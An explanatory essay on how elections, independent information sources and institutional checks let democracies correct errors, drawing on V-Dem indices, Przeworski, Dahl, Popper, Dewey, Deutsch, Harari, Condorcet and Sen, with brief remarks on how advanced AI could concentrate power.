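# Information flows, self-correction and checks on power in democracies, and what advanced AI could change

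## Why elections alone do not show how democratic a country is

Democracy is a form of government in which citizens choose their rulers and can replace them. Nearly every account of it includes competitive elections, but accounts differ over what else a country needs for its elections to be meaningful. Writers from the philosopher Karl Popper to the historian Yuval Noah Harari have stressed a society's ability to correct its errors, which seems to need both information that rulers do not control and institutions that can overrule them. The question has become more pressing with the prospect of advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do, including running projects with little supervision. Some researchers fear that whoever controls such systems could gain power over politics or the economy that nobody else could reduce. Judging that fear requires some idea of what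 restrains power now, and how much of that restraint comes from elections.

An *electoral democracy*, in the plain sense, is any system in which competitive elections decide who governs. Many governments hold regular elections that carry little risk of removing them from power. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counted 92 autocracies at the end of 2025, using data from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg that rates countries on hundreds of political attributes. Only 35 were closed autocracies, which hold no multiparty elections for the executive. The other 57 were electoral autocracies, where several parties compete for the top office but freedom of expression, freedom of association and the fairness of the vote are inadequate. About 3.8 billion people, 46% of the world's population, live in electoral autocracies.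 The label describes the conditions of the election, and an incumbent can lose even an unfair one, but in entrenched cases such as Russia the government stays in power after each vote.

These totals are less certain than they look. Nord and colleagues place 21 countries so close to the line between democracy and autocracy that measurement error could move them across it. India, with 1.4 billion people by the count of Our World in Data, makes up more than a third of the 3.8 billion, so the population share depends heavily on how that one country is classified. Open's *Assembly Elections 2026* (2026), a commentary in an Indian magazine, relays a related complaint about V-Dem's population-weighted averages, that it makes sense to average income across people but not to speak of an "average global democrat". Nord and colleagues defend the weighting by arguing that democracy is rule by the people,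 so it matters how many people enjoy it. Weighting does not affect the count of 57 countries, but it does change the trend. The world's level of democracy is back to that of 1978 when weighted by population, and to that of 1995 when each country is counted once.

### The case for a minimal definition

One response is that these countries don't hold competitive elections, so even a minimal definition of democracy excludes them. The economist Joseph Schumpeter gave the classic minimal definition in 1942, describing democracy as a system in which would-be rulers compete for votes and the winners govern. Equality, participation and wise policy may follow, but they are not part of the definition.

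The political scientist Adam Przeworski gave this view its best-known defence in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999). He complains that people credit democracy with almost everything they find desirable, and asks whether electing rulers is really so little. If a society has a common good that reasonable people could discover together, voting only saves time. Przeworski starts instead from the premise that some conflicts of interest and value survive all discussion, an approach he traces to Schumpeter and the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen in an interview on the podcast In Pursuit of Development. On that premise, it is remarkable that people with guns obey people without them because of a count of ballots.

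To isolate what makes them obey, Przeworski removes the voters and lets a coin, which need not be fair, pick the government. The winner takes a share *x* of whatever there is to divide, more than half, and the loser gets 1 − *x*. At the end of the term they toss again, and the incumbent wins with probability *e*. The loser could rebel. The winner could refuse to toss again. Each compares two values:

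- for the winner, *x* plus the value of all future rounds, against the expected value of a violent conflict;
- for the loser, 1 − *x* plus the value of all future rounds, against the same alternative.

If two rivals both do better by obeying a coin toss that decides who governs, peace needs no outside enforcer. In an invented example, the winner takes 70 of the 100 units available each round, the coin is fair, and rebelling would leave the loser with 40 a round after the damage is subtracted. Obeying brings the loser 30 now but an average of 50 in every later round. A loser who values the next round at more than half as much as the present one will therefore obey. Nobody has voted, and governing well does not improve the incumbent's chance of winning the next toss. The prospect of taking turns is enough to prevent bloodshed, which is also the benefit Popper claimed for democracy.

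Przeworski argues that votes, unlike a coin toss, provide information about each side's strength. From the count of supporters, the losers can judge roughly how a fight would go, and the winners can judge how much resistance they would meet if they took too much. Dictatorships lack this information and need secret police to get it. He concedes that vote counts are a weaker guide to physical force once war depends on professionals and technology rather than numbers of people, but votes still show who would object, and to what.

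This is a serious argument, because a country where voters can peacefully dismiss a bad government has something of great value even if its press is dull and its parliament corrupt. But the result depends on *e*. If whoever holds office wins 95 tosses in 100 and the other numbers stay the same, the loser waits twenty rounds on average for a turn, and obeys only if the next round is worth more than 91% of the present one. Przeworski allows for incumbents who tilt the odds, and shows that fear of revolt may still lead them to moderate themselves if rebellion would harm both sides enough.

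He also grants that holding elections does not guarantee that they will continue. In his data, democracies were more likely to fall when one party held over two-thirds of the seats in the legislature, and lasted longer when the head of government changed fairly often. Income mattered most. A democracy's expected life was about eight years where income per person was under $1,000, and none had fallen where it was above $6,055 (both in 1985 dollars). Hungary is much richer than that, yet V-Dem now lists it as an electoral autocracy. Whether it is a counterexample depends on the disputed definition of democracy, since under a minimal one a country stays democratic as long as its voters can remove the government. Assessments of the present differ in a similar way. In ECPS's interview *Professor Przeworski*, he says there is no worldwide crisis of democracy, while Nord and colleagues find more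 countries moving towards autocracy in the last few years than at any earlier time.

### Dahl's requirements

*Who Decides What Is Democratic?* (Przeworski, 2024) calls a regime democratic if and only if people are free to choose governments and to remove them. The American political scientist Robert Dahl had already considered what that freedom requires in *Polyarchy* (1971). The title is his word for the real systems closest to the democratic ideal. Dahl argued that citizens need the opportunity to work out what they want, to express it, and to have it count equally in what the government does. A ballot helps citizens express a preference, but it does little for a voter who has heard only the government's version of its own record, or who could not lawfully join others to put up a rival.

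Dahl's list of requirements therefore covers more than elections. It includes the right to vote, the right to stand for office, free and fair elections, and institutions that make policy depend on votes. It also includes freedom to form and join organisations, freedom of expression, the right of leaders to compete for support, and alternative sources of information. The last requirement is close to the idea of an *independent channel*, meaning a source of public information whose content no ruler or other source controls. Under this definition, ten newspapers whose content one ministry controls include no independent channels.

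Dahl's point holds even under Przeworski's minimalist definition of democracy. To the extent that control over the news wins elections, a government with that control has biased the election in its favor without tampering with the vote. A minimalist can accept this and still object to making Dahl's condition part of the definition. Przeworski worries that when people say "unless there is *x*, it is not democracy", they are often presenting a value as a definition, or using a definition to settle a question that should have been tested.

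### From a list to a number

V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1, turns Dahl's list into a measurement. (V-Dem thus uses "electoral democracy" in a more demanding sense than the plain one above.) Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *Methodology*, set out its five components, each also between 0 and 1:

- elected officials (*E*): whether the chief executive and the legislature hold office through elections;
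- suffrage (*S*): the share of adult citizens with a legal right to vote;
- clean elections (*C*): the absence of fraud, vote buying, intimidation and violence;
- freedom of association (*A*): whether parties and civil society groups can form and operate;
- freedom of expression and alternative sources of information (*X*).

For the last of these, V-Dem (2026) lists indicators such as censorship, harassment of journalists, self-censorship, media bias, and the range of political perspectives in print and broadcasting. The index is the average of a product and a weighted sum:

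Index = ½ (*E* × *S* × *C* × *A* × *X*) + ½ (*E*/8 + *S*/8 + *C*/4 + *A*/4 + *X*/4)

The two halves reflect different ideas of how a definition works. If every requirement is necessary, the scores should be multiplied, so that a zero on any one makes the result zero. Universal suffrage, for example, is worth little where the opposition cannot run. If requirements can partly substitute for one another, the scores should be added. Coppedge and colleagues give the example of Switzerland before 1971, which restricted the suffrage but left the people it excluded free to organise, strike and read independent media. It was surely less undemocratic than Mussolini's Italy. Coppedge and colleagues saw no strong reason to prefer either approach, so they weighted the two equally. In the sum, elected officials and suffrage each get half the weight of the other components because a country can score well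 on them through formal rules alone. Under V-Dem's codebook, even sham elections count towards the elected officials component.

| Case | Weighted sum | Product | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five components at 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.590 | 0.745 |
| Expression falls to 0.3, the rest stay at 0.9 | 0.750 | 0.197 | 0.473 |
| Suffrage falls to 0.3, the rest stay at 0.9 | 0.825 | 0.197 | 0.511 |
| Elected officials and suffrage at 1, the rest at 0.2 | 0.400 | 0.008 | 0.204 |

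In the second row, the same people may vote and the count is as clean as in the first, yet the index drops from about 0.75 to about 0.47. That is below 0.5, roughly the level at which observers start to call a country an electoral democracy in a minimal sense. Most of the drop comes from the product in the formula. If the clean elections score fell to 0.3 instead, the index would be the same, 0.473, so a silenced press lowers the index as much as a dirty election. The last row shows the façade, where everyone may vote and every office is elective, but the score is 0.2.

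None of this is evidence that Dahl was right, because the formula assumes that information and association matter as much as clean voting and so gives lower scores where they are missing. Coppedge and colleagues report that purely additive, purely multiplicative and differently weighted versions correlate with the official one at 0.94 to 0.99. This suggests that the choice of formula makes little difference, but the correlations are high because the components mostly rise and fall together, which also makes it hard to separate their effects. A study linking press freedom to high scores on this index would partly be correlating press freedom with itself. Evidence that independent channels restrain governments has to come from outside the index.

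### Checks, and power that no election reaches

The index also leaves out most of what courts and legislatures do between elections. A *check* is a person or body that can stop, expose or punish someone else's misuse of power. *Constraining Governments* (Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova, 2020) treats accountability as constraints on a government's use of political power, and sorts these constraints by who applies them. Voters apply *vertical* accountability through elections and parties. Other state bodies, such as legislatures, courts, prosecutors and ombudsmen, apply *horizontal* accountability by demanding information and by questioning and punishing officials. The media and civil society apply *diagonal* accountability. They cannot dismiss a minister, but they can publish what the minister did, which may prompt voters or judges to act.

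V-Dem brings the horizontal kind in through a separate Liberal Democracy Index. It combines the electoral score *P* with a score *L* for civil liberties, the rule of law, and judicial and legislative limits on the executive:

Liberal index = ¼ *P*^1.585 + ¼ *L* + ½ (*P*^1.585 × *L*)

The designers chose the exponent so that a country with *P* at 0.5 and a perfect *L* scores 0.5. If *L* falls from 0.9 to 0.3 in the healthy country from the first row of the table, where *P* is 0.745, the liberal index halves from 0.66 to 0.33 and the electoral index does not change. According to Nord and colleagues, something similar happened in the United States in 2025. The score for legislative constraints on the president fell by a third in one year, to its lowest level in over a century, while the electoral components stayed stable. V-Dem reclassified the country from a liberal democracy to an electoral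 democracy.

V-Dem's policy brief *Political Accountability* reports that high levels of vertical accountability appear before high levels of the other kinds. This fits the idea that voters are the foundation, though coming first does not make vertical accountability a cause. But when democracies decline, freedom of expression is often the first thing to weaken, according to Nord and colleagues. Between 2015 and 2025 it worsened substantially in 44 countries, compared with 22 for clean elections. If that pattern holds, someone who watches only the conduct of elections will often notice the decline late.

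Checks on power are meant to prevent *power concentration*, a shift of important decisions to a small group that others can no longer effectively resist or remove. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. They call power concentration "extreme" only when AI lets a few actors severely disempower a majority of people, in a way that becomes entrenched and that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. Its political form includes coups, surveillance, repression and *democratic backsliding*, in which those in office slowly weaken democratic institutions. In its economic form, AI displaces income from work, a handful of developers capture most of the gains, or one firm controls infrastructure that governments and industries cannot do without and uses it to dictate terms.

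V-Dem's electoral and accountability indices cover governments, so they would capture much of a concentration of political power but could miss a concentration of economic power. A country could keep high scores on all five electoral components while a few companies took over decisions about work, prices and access to information. Voters don't elect the owners of those companies and could influence them only indirectly, through a government still able and willing to overrule them.

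## Four accounts of democracy as a system that corrects its errors

Dahl's requirements describe what a democracy contains. Other accounts of democracy focus on *self-correction*, an institution's ability to detect its own errors or abuses, admit them and reverse them. Popper and Harari each built an account on some version of this idea, as did the philosopher John Dewey and the political scientist Karl Deutsch. They disagree about where errors come from, and therefore about which institutions matter most for correcting them.

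### Popper on getting rid of bad rulers

Popper thought that political philosophers since Plato had asked the wrong question, "Who should rule?" Answers such as the wise, the workers or the majority all assume that power must ultimately rest with someone. Stabroek News' *How can we minimise misrule?* (2016) points out that anyone who starts from this assumption has already dismissed the possibility of controlling the rulers. "The majority" is no safer than the other answers, because a majority can vote a tyrant into power.

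Popper's own argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody has a reliable method for choosing good rulers.
2. Bad rulers can do terrible damage if they stay, and removing them by force costs lives.
3. People should therefore design institutions on the assumption that rulers will sometimes be bad, and make sure above all that they can dismiss a government without bloodshed.

Popper was willing to call a system in which people can do this a democracy, though he didn't think the word was worth arguing about. From this, Popper (1988) concluded in *The open society and its enemies revisited*, an article for *The Economist*, that two large parties are better than many. Proportional representation tends to produce coalitions, in which a party can lose votes and still keep its ministers, and each partner can blame the others. Voters who want to dismiss a government need to know who was responsible.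 A party that has governed alone and then lost also has more reason to examine its own mistakes.

Popper took the same attitude to policy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* traces his defence of democracy largely to his view of scientific method. On that view, scientists can never prove a general theory true, but they can find out where it fails, and knowledge grows as they drop what fails. Popper wanted governments to use "piecemeal social engineering", meaning limited, reversible reforms whose results officials compare with what they expected. A government that remakes a whole society at once changes too many things for anyone to tell which one caused a bad result. It also needs decades without interruption, so it has a motive to silence unreasonable complaints, and it will silence reasonable ones along with them.

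Popper's case for small steps is weaker than his case for removing governments peacefully, because some reforms have to be made all at once. A country can't switch the side of the road it drives on one district at a time. Popper's reasoning supports a preference for reforms whose effects people can see and reverse, and small reforms usually qualify.

The removal test also has a gap. Project Syndicate's *Democracy without democrats* considers what happens when the people who lose office believe in democracy but their successors may not. Voters could then remove a government once and never be able to do so again. The same problem arises in Przeworski's coin-toss account, where peace depends on everyone expecting another toss.

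### Dewey and Anderson on policies as experiments

Popper saw citizens chiefly as critics who judge what a government has done, but Dewey expected more from them. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), Dewey answered the journalist Walter Lippmann, who doubted that ordinary people could know enough to direct modern government. Dewey granted that experts often know best how to fix a problem, but he argued that they must learn from the people affected what the problem is, just as a shoemaker must ask the wearer where the shoe pinches. He added that experts who lose touch with the people they serve acquire private interests. He concluded that governments should treat policies as working hypotheses, watch their consequences closely and revise them.

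The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson turned this into an explicit model in *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006), which compares three explanations of how democracies might arrive at good decisions. The first is the jury theorem, a result about majority votes among independent voters. The second is the "diversity trumps ability" theorem, according to which a varied group of problem-solvers can, under certain conditions, outperform a group of the best individuals. The third is Dewey's model. Anderson finds that Dewey's model best accounts for the way democracies include people with different knowledge, mix voting with discussion, and collect feedback through such means as periodic elections and protests.

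On this account, knowledge of a policy's effects is scattered, because what the policy does to people depends on where they live, what work they do and what position they hold. Nobody can foresee all of those effects. A government therefore needs to hear from a wide range of people before it decides, and again once the policy is running. Rights to speak, organise, protest and vote let people pass on this information and give officials a reason to act on it. Votes alone would inform officials poorly, because a vote against the government doesn't show what went wrong. Officials can learn that from press reports and petitions, which also arrive between elections.

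Anderson illustrates the point with community forestry groups in South Asia, village bodies that manage local woodland. These groups suppressed women's participation, and Anderson argues that they learned less as a result. In many such villages women collect most of the firewood, so they know which rules households can live with and which ones people will break. A committee of men could hold a fair vote on closing a forest without that knowledge. This one case shows how exclusion can cause error, but not how much error it causes in a typical democracy.

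Dewey also applied the idea beyond government. In the chapter *Search for the Great Community*, he wrote that democracy has to affect the family, the school, industry and religion, and that government institutions are only a mechanism for putting it into effect. This makes his account the easiest of the four to apply to private power. A company whose decisions affect millions of people needs their feedback for the same reason a ministry does, and it may have even less incentive to seek it.

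### Deutsch on power as the ability not to learn

Dewey's argument doesn't explain why officials would ignore bad news they receive. An answer came from Karl Deutsch, who was born in Prague in 1912 and settled in the United States after a warning in 1938 not to return home. According to *Karl W. Deutsch* (Taylor and Russett, 2020), his political theory owed much to conversations with his friend Norbert Wiener, the mathematician behind cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Deutsch applied Wiener's ideas to the state in *The Nerves of Government* (1963).

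Seibel's *Berechnendes Regieren* (2012) describes the feedback loop at the core of Deutsch's book. A state's "receptors" bring in information about its surroundings. Officials analyse and filter this information, then pass it to a centre that compares it with memories of earlier actions and their results. The centre issues instructions, and their results come back through the receptors as new information, so the state can check whether it is getting closer to its goal. Deutsch's main thesis was that a system cannot survive in the long run if something blocks or misdirects its ability to learn.

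Two of Deutsch's quantities show why a loop can exist and still work badly. *Lag* is the delay between an event and the response to it, and *gain* is the size of the response. Suppose that a policy is 100 units off target, and that each year the government corrects for the whole of the error it measured most recently. With up-to-date figures it reaches the target in one year. With figures a year old, its error at the end of each year is

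new error = present error − last year's error

If the error was also 100 last year, the sequence runs 100, 0, −100, −100, 0, 100 and repeats forever, because each year the government corrects for all of last year's error instead of the current one. If it corrects for only a quarter of last year's error, the sequence runs 100, 75, 50, 31 and settles toward zero. This supports Popper's preference for modest reforms with an argument he did not use, that smaller corrections are steadier when feedback comes late.

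Deutsch's best-known contribution is his definition of power as "the ability to afford not to learn", which Senghaas (2012), in *Practising Politics with Alert Senses*, considers subtler than most rival definitions. Learning is hard for a government because changing course means admitting a mistake, disappointing the allies who profited from it and giving up plans it cared about. Weak actors learn anyway because the alternative is worse. A small shopkeeper who ignores customers, for example, goes out of business. An actor with enough power can carry on as before and make other people bear the consequences.

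A simple inequality shows how this connects concentrated power with error. Let *H* be the harm a policy does each year, *s* the share of that harm that comes back to the ruler through lost votes, lost revenue or unrest, and *k* the cost to the ruler of changing course. A self-interested ruler changes course only when

*sH* > *k*, or equivalently *H* > *k*/*s*

If *k* is 10 and a fifth of the harm reaches the ruler, correction begins once the harm passes 50. If only a fiftieth reaches the ruler, the harm has to pass 500. A powerful ruler's mistakes therefore last longer and grow larger, even if the ruler starts out just as clever and well-meaning as anyone else and makes no more mistakes. The ruler also has less reason to fund honest measurements of *H*, so the error may stay hidden.

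According to Senghaas, the symptoms that Deutsch associated with failures of learning include a narrowing flow of information from outside, a breakdown of the internal controls that check a system's conduct, loss of memory, and loss of the capacity to rearrange even part of the system. Taylor and Russett report that Deutsch called the Soviet Union "all mouth and no ear". Seibel writes that Deutsch also suggested that the history of revolutions could be written as a history of governments with poor internal information.

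The definition describes an incentive, so a ruler who does not have to learn may still choose to. Some power of this kind is also useful. A government that gave in to every complaint would never finish a railway or a pension reform, and Senghaas too calls power an indispensable resource. The danger Deutsch identified grows as others lose the ability to penalize the ruler for mistakes. The same applies to a monopoly whose customers have no other supplier.

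### Harari on networks and their correcting mechanisms

Harari's *Nexus* (2024) treats political systems as networks through which information moves. He starts from the claim that power always comes from cooperation among large numbers of people, which shared stories make possible whether or not they are true. According to *X Factors*, Cullen's 2025 review of the book, Harari then argues against the belief that truth will win if information flows freely. The printing press spread science, but it also spread *The Hammer of the Witches*, a manual for witch-hunters that sold far more copies than Copernicus's book on the movements of the planets.

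Harari argues that every network will hold false beliefs, so a society needs institutions whose members benefit from finding errors, including their own. His model is experimental science. *A Way with Words, Part 3* (2024) quotes him describing a dictatorship as a centralised information network without strong self-correcting mechanisms, and a democracy as a distributed network that has them. Barcelona City Council's *Nexus* (2025) describes the legislature, the executive, the courts, the press and universities as nodes of the distributed network that keep one another in check. Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* summarises his argument that in a totalitarian system all information flows to a centre that can't cope with it, and nobody else has the standing to correct the damaging mistakes that result. Harari thinks AI might remove part of that disadvantage.

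Both halves of the definition are necessary. Thousands of independent printers formed a distributed network, yet they helped spread a witch craze. A single research institute may correct its own errors well and still leave the rest of society unprotected.

Harari also limits what voters may do. Wink (2025), in notes on the book, records the example that 99% of voters may not vote to kill the other 1%. One reason for the limit is moral, since Harari holds that democracy guarantees everyone certain liberties. The other is that a majority can be wrong, and if it closes the courts and the opposition newspapers, it also removes the means by which it might discover and undo its mistake. The limit partly answers the question Popper left open about successors who don't believe in democracy. It identifies the decisions voters should put out of reach, but some court or official still has to refuse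 when a majority tries to take them.

According to Cullen's summary, Harari concedes that the many sources of information that make conversation and self-correction possible also invite conflict and weaken institutions.

### One error, followed through five steps

"Self-correction" covers several abilities, and a country can have some without the others. Someone has to detect an error, publicise it, contest the official defence of it, decide that it must end, and reverse it. All five happened with Britain's poll tax. Margaret Thatcher's government replaced the local property tax with a flat charge on nearly every adult, so a rich household and a modest one in the same district often owed the same amount. The tax began in Scotland in April 1989 and in England and Wales a year later.

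1. *Detect.* Households could see what the tax meant for them as soon as the bills came. Some Conservative members of parliament had foreseen the trouble in 1988 and tried to link the charge to income.
2. *Publicise.* Newspapers, opinion polls and campaign groups turned millions of private bills into a national grievance.
3. *Contest.* The government argued that everyone who used local services should help to pay for them. Its opponents marched, and great numbers of people refused to pay. A demonstration in London in March 1990 ended in a riot.
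4. *Decide.* Conservative members of parliament, afraid of losing the next election and also divided over Europe, forced Thatcher out in November 1990. The following March her successor's government announced that it would scrap the tax.
5. *Reverse.* A new tax based on property values replaced it in April 1993.

Popper would look first at the fourth step, where politicians peacefully got rid of a prime minister because they feared that voters would otherwise get rid of them. Yet no general election took place between the first tax bill sent out in Scotland and the decision to abolish the tax. Voters had, in a formal sense, approved the tax in 1987, when they re-elected Thatcher with it in her party's manifesto. The prospect of dismissal led politicians to act because other people had already completed the first three steps.

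Dewey and Anderson would emphasise detection and contest. Scotland had in effect tested the tax a year early, and the government went ahead in England and Wales without acting on the result. Ministers learned things about the tax from non-payment and protest that they could not have learned from the 1987 vote. Deutsch would ask why the news took so long to change anything. A majority of about a hundred seats allowed the government to withstand a great deal of anger. In terms of the inequality above, it kept *s* low until the next election drew near. Harari would point to the number of separate bodies that had to stay open for the complaint to get from households to the cabinet, and to the government's inability to shut them. Under a centralised system, every household might have detected the same problem without the complaint going any further.

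The accounts differ accordingly over what elections are for. Deutsch's entry in the table is an inference from his definition of power.

| Account | Main source of lasting error | What elections are for |
|---|---|---|
| Popper | Rulers whom nobody can remove | Dismissing a government without violence |
| Dewey and Anderson | Knowledge that never reaches the people deciding | One form of feedback, and an occasion for public discussion |
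| Deutsch | Actors who can ignore feedback at no cost to themselves | Making it expensive for rulers not to learn |
| Harari | False beliefs in a network whose centre nobody can correct | One correcting mechanism, which depends on the others |

These differences affect the design of institutions. Popper wanted it to be clear who is to blame, which favours two large parties. Anderson's concern for scattered knowledge gives some reason to want more parties in parliament, even though that makes it harder to tell who is responsible.

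### When people disagree about what counts as an error

Thatcher's allies would have objected to calling the poll tax an error. Many of them believed that people who voted for higher council spending should feel its cost, and the tax was meant to ensure they did. A thermostat can correct itself because somebody has set a target temperature, but in politics people often don't agree on the target. Seibel reports that political cybernetics failed for this reason in the 1970s. Its designs were precise on paper, but society did not agree on what happiness or prosperity was or which goals to pursue. Przeworski's premise that some conflicts survive all discussion also implies that people will not always agree on a target.

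Democratic theorists have raised a similar objection to the idea that democracy deserves support because it finds good answers. Festenstein's *Does Dewey have an epistemic argument for democracy* counts followers of Hannah Arendt and John Rawls among the sceptics, along with theorists who value conflict itself and others who value fair procedure. Fabienne Peter's *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* adds the more specific worry that a theory that measures democracy by correct answers will tend to treat people who go on dissenting as mistaken, when their dissent may be what clarifies a badly understood issue.

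The best reply begins by narrowing the claim. Many policies fail by the standards of the people who made them. The poll tax did, because it was meant to fund councils and great numbers of people refused to pay it. Abuses such as theft from the treasury or torture in police cells also count as failures under rules that the government itself professes. For the remaining cases, Dewey answered that people revise their aims as well as their methods when they see what pursuing those aims involves. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) builds this idea into a general definition of control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and treats an inability to change goals as one way of losing it.

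On this reading, a democracy is self-correcting if people can reopen decisions, including the decision about what they wanted. Even groups with opposed interests have reason to value that, as long as none of them expects to win every time. But reopening a decision about who bears a loss will often move the loss from one group to another, and calling that a correction hides the fact that somebody lost. The accounts are therefore most convincing when applied to factual mistakes and abuses of office.

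### Whether the theory could be wrong

Reviewers of *Nexus* have complained that it fits history loosely. Australian Book Review's *Out of the loop* (2024) calls Harari's framework stimulating but simplified, and says he sometimes picks the examples that suit him. *The Fallibility of Nexus Chapter 4*, a blog post, agrees that self-correction is better than the alternative but says Harari overrates how fast and how well it works.

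A more serious version of this complaint is that no event could count against Harari's theory, because its categories are so elastic. He can credit strong mechanisms when a democracy corrects a mistake and blame weak ones when it doesn't. If a dictatorship changes course, he can say it must have had some mechanism too. Popper would have refused to call the theory scientific because it can't be tested in this way.

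This defect can be fixed because each of the five steps can be observed. A researcher could take failures that occur under every kind of government, such as a dangerous medicine or a collapsing school building, and record when someone first noticed the danger, when the public heard of it, and when officials acted. The researcher would separately rate how independent each country's courts and press were, before looking at the outcomes. If countries with more independent courts and press took just as long to act and suffered just as much damage, Harari's general claim would be in doubt. This comparison also avoids the circularity in V-Dem's electoral index, where a free press raises the score by definition.

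### Escaping crises without learning from them

The political theorist David Runciman accepts that democracies recover from their mistakes but denies that they learn from them. His book *The Confidence Trap* (2013) follows established democracies through seven crises between 1918 and 2008. In his telling, they blunder into trouble, seem paralysed, and then improvise their way out, because they are flexible enough to try one thing after another. Each escape strengthens the belief that democracy will always cope. This confidence is a trap because it is partly justified, and it encourages politicians and voters to let the next problem grow, since they expect to deal with it when they must.

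This is a problem for Deutsch and Dewey, who expected a healthy system to get better at steering as it gained experience. Deutsch's definition also applies uncomfortably here, because a long record of successful rescues itself lets a country afford not to learn. The problem is smaller for Popper, who promised only that people could stop a bad government, and a country can do that every decade without learning from it.

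One objection to Runciman is that lessons sometimes outlive the people who learned them because someone has built them into an institution. After the bank failures of the early 1930s, the United States created federal deposit insurance, which gave ordinary savers much less reason to join a run. In 2008 the most dangerous runs struck kinds of lending that the insurance did not cover, and central bankers who had studied the 1930s lent on an enormous scale to contain them. This is real learning, but narrower than Dewey hoped for, because the country had learned a good deal about the old crisis but too little about how a new one might start.

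Runciman's objection is strongest where damage builds slowly or cannot be undone. A government that repeals a tax four years late can still refund part of the money. But once a change has removed the people or institutions able to reverse it, improvising will not work, so the government has to correct such decisions before the crisis.

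## How independent sources of information expose errors and abuse

A government can correct a mistake before it becomes a crisis only if somebody notices it in time. Independent sources of information help in two ways. First, when many people each know a little, they can pool their judgements so that errors in different directions cancel out. This works best when the sources are independent of one another. Second, when an official has done something wrong, voters and other officials can learn from a single report what happened and who was responsible, provided that the official doesn't control the source.

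### Pooling judgements

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the best-known result about pooling judgments. His jury theorem assumes that a group chooses by majority between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability of picking the correct option, greater than one half, and the voters are independent, so one voter's mistake makes another's no more likely. Condorcet concluded that a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and that its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

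For an odd number of voters *n*, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*. If each voter is right 55% of the time, three voters give a correct majority 57.5% of the time, 101 voters about 84%, and 1,001 voters 99.9%. Nobody in the larger groups knows more than anyone in the smaller ones, so the whole gain comes from mistakes that cancel out. A common bias reverses the result. If each voter is right only 45% of the time, 101 voters give a correct majority about 16% of the time, and the crowd does much worse than one person would.

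Now suppose that with probability 0.9 all 101 voters repeat what they read in one newspaper, which is right 55% of the time, and otherwise judge independently as before. The majority is then right with probability

0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.84 ≈ 0.58

Adding voters hardly helps when they rely on a shared source. Even an unlimited crowd of them would be right only 59.5% of the time, while seven people who judged independently would be right 61% of the time. Independence therefore matters more than the number of voters. A chatbot that millions of people consult could become such a shared source.

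But sharing a source can help when the source is good. If the newspaper were right 90% of the time, the group that mostly copied it would be right about 89% of the time, more often than the independent crowd. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that voters' independence and their competence are in fundamental tension. One reason is that people often become competent by learning from the same good evidence. However, a group that copies one source has no protection if that source becomes unreliable. If a new owner started to lie and the newspaper were right only 20% of the time, the group would be right 26% of the time.

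Real voters read the same news and talk to each other, so they routinely violate Condorcet's assumption of independence. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a replacement theorem from weaker premises, in which large groups are fallible but still do better than small ones. In the newspaper example, too, accuracy rises with the number of voters and then levels off well short of certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes other results that also contradict Condorcet's first conclusion, that larger groups do better. In those results, a group of limited and possibly small size does best. Condorcet's theorem is useful for understanding what independence can add, but it doesn't reliably indicate how often actual elections get things right, especially when voters disagree about goals and neither option is simply correct.

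### Monitoring officials

Extra outlets help with monitoring because only one of them has to find the story. If each of *n* outlets independently has a chance *r* of uncovering a theft, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. With ten outlets and a 20% chance each, at least one of them will uncover it 89% of the time. If all ten reprint the work of one newsroom, the chance falls to 20%. Media capture (control through payment, ownership, licences or threats) can reduce it to zero.

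Exposure then has to change what somebody does. In *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (2002), the economists Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess model how it could do so in disaster relief, and test the model on Indian data. The model has three kinds of politician. Altruists always help the victims and selfish politicians never do, so news doesn't change what either does. Opportunists help if it improves their chance of re-election. Citizens who learn that the incumbent helped will vote for the incumbent, because they know that he or she isn't selfish. An opportunist therefore adds effort until the extra chance of winning no longer justifies doing more.

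In an invented example, vulnerable people make up 40% of the electorate, and 60% of those who hear about the relief vote. If better news coverage raises the share who hear about it by 10 percentage points, the incumbent gains votes from 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 2.4% of the electorate, which could decide a close race. An incumbent who is certain to win or certain to lose gains nothing from these votes, and in the model an opportunist in that position makes no effort. News and competitive elections therefore depend on each other. In the inequality derived from Deutsch's definition of power, news raises *s*, the share of the harm that comes back to the ruler, but only if votes could change whether the ruler stays in office.

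### Famine and the free press

In *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), the economist Amartya Sen made the most famous claim about monitoring, that no independent democracy with a relatively free press had ever had a substantial famine. Famines kill mainly the poor, and a government can save them by restoring their incomes, for example through public jobs, so that they can buy food. Sen argued that this is easy enough that elections, opposition parties and independent newspapers will force a government to do it. India had famines under British rule as late as 1943 but none after independence, while China's famine of 1959 to 1961 killed tens of millions of people.

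India's history before 1947 supports the idea that famines continued because the government lacked incentives to prevent them. Besley and Burgess note that British administrators had detailed famine codes from 1880 onwards, which told local officials what warning signs to look for and how to respond. Major famines still followed in 1896, 1899 and 1943. But independence changed much besides the press and the vote, so comparing India before and after it can't show how much either contributed.

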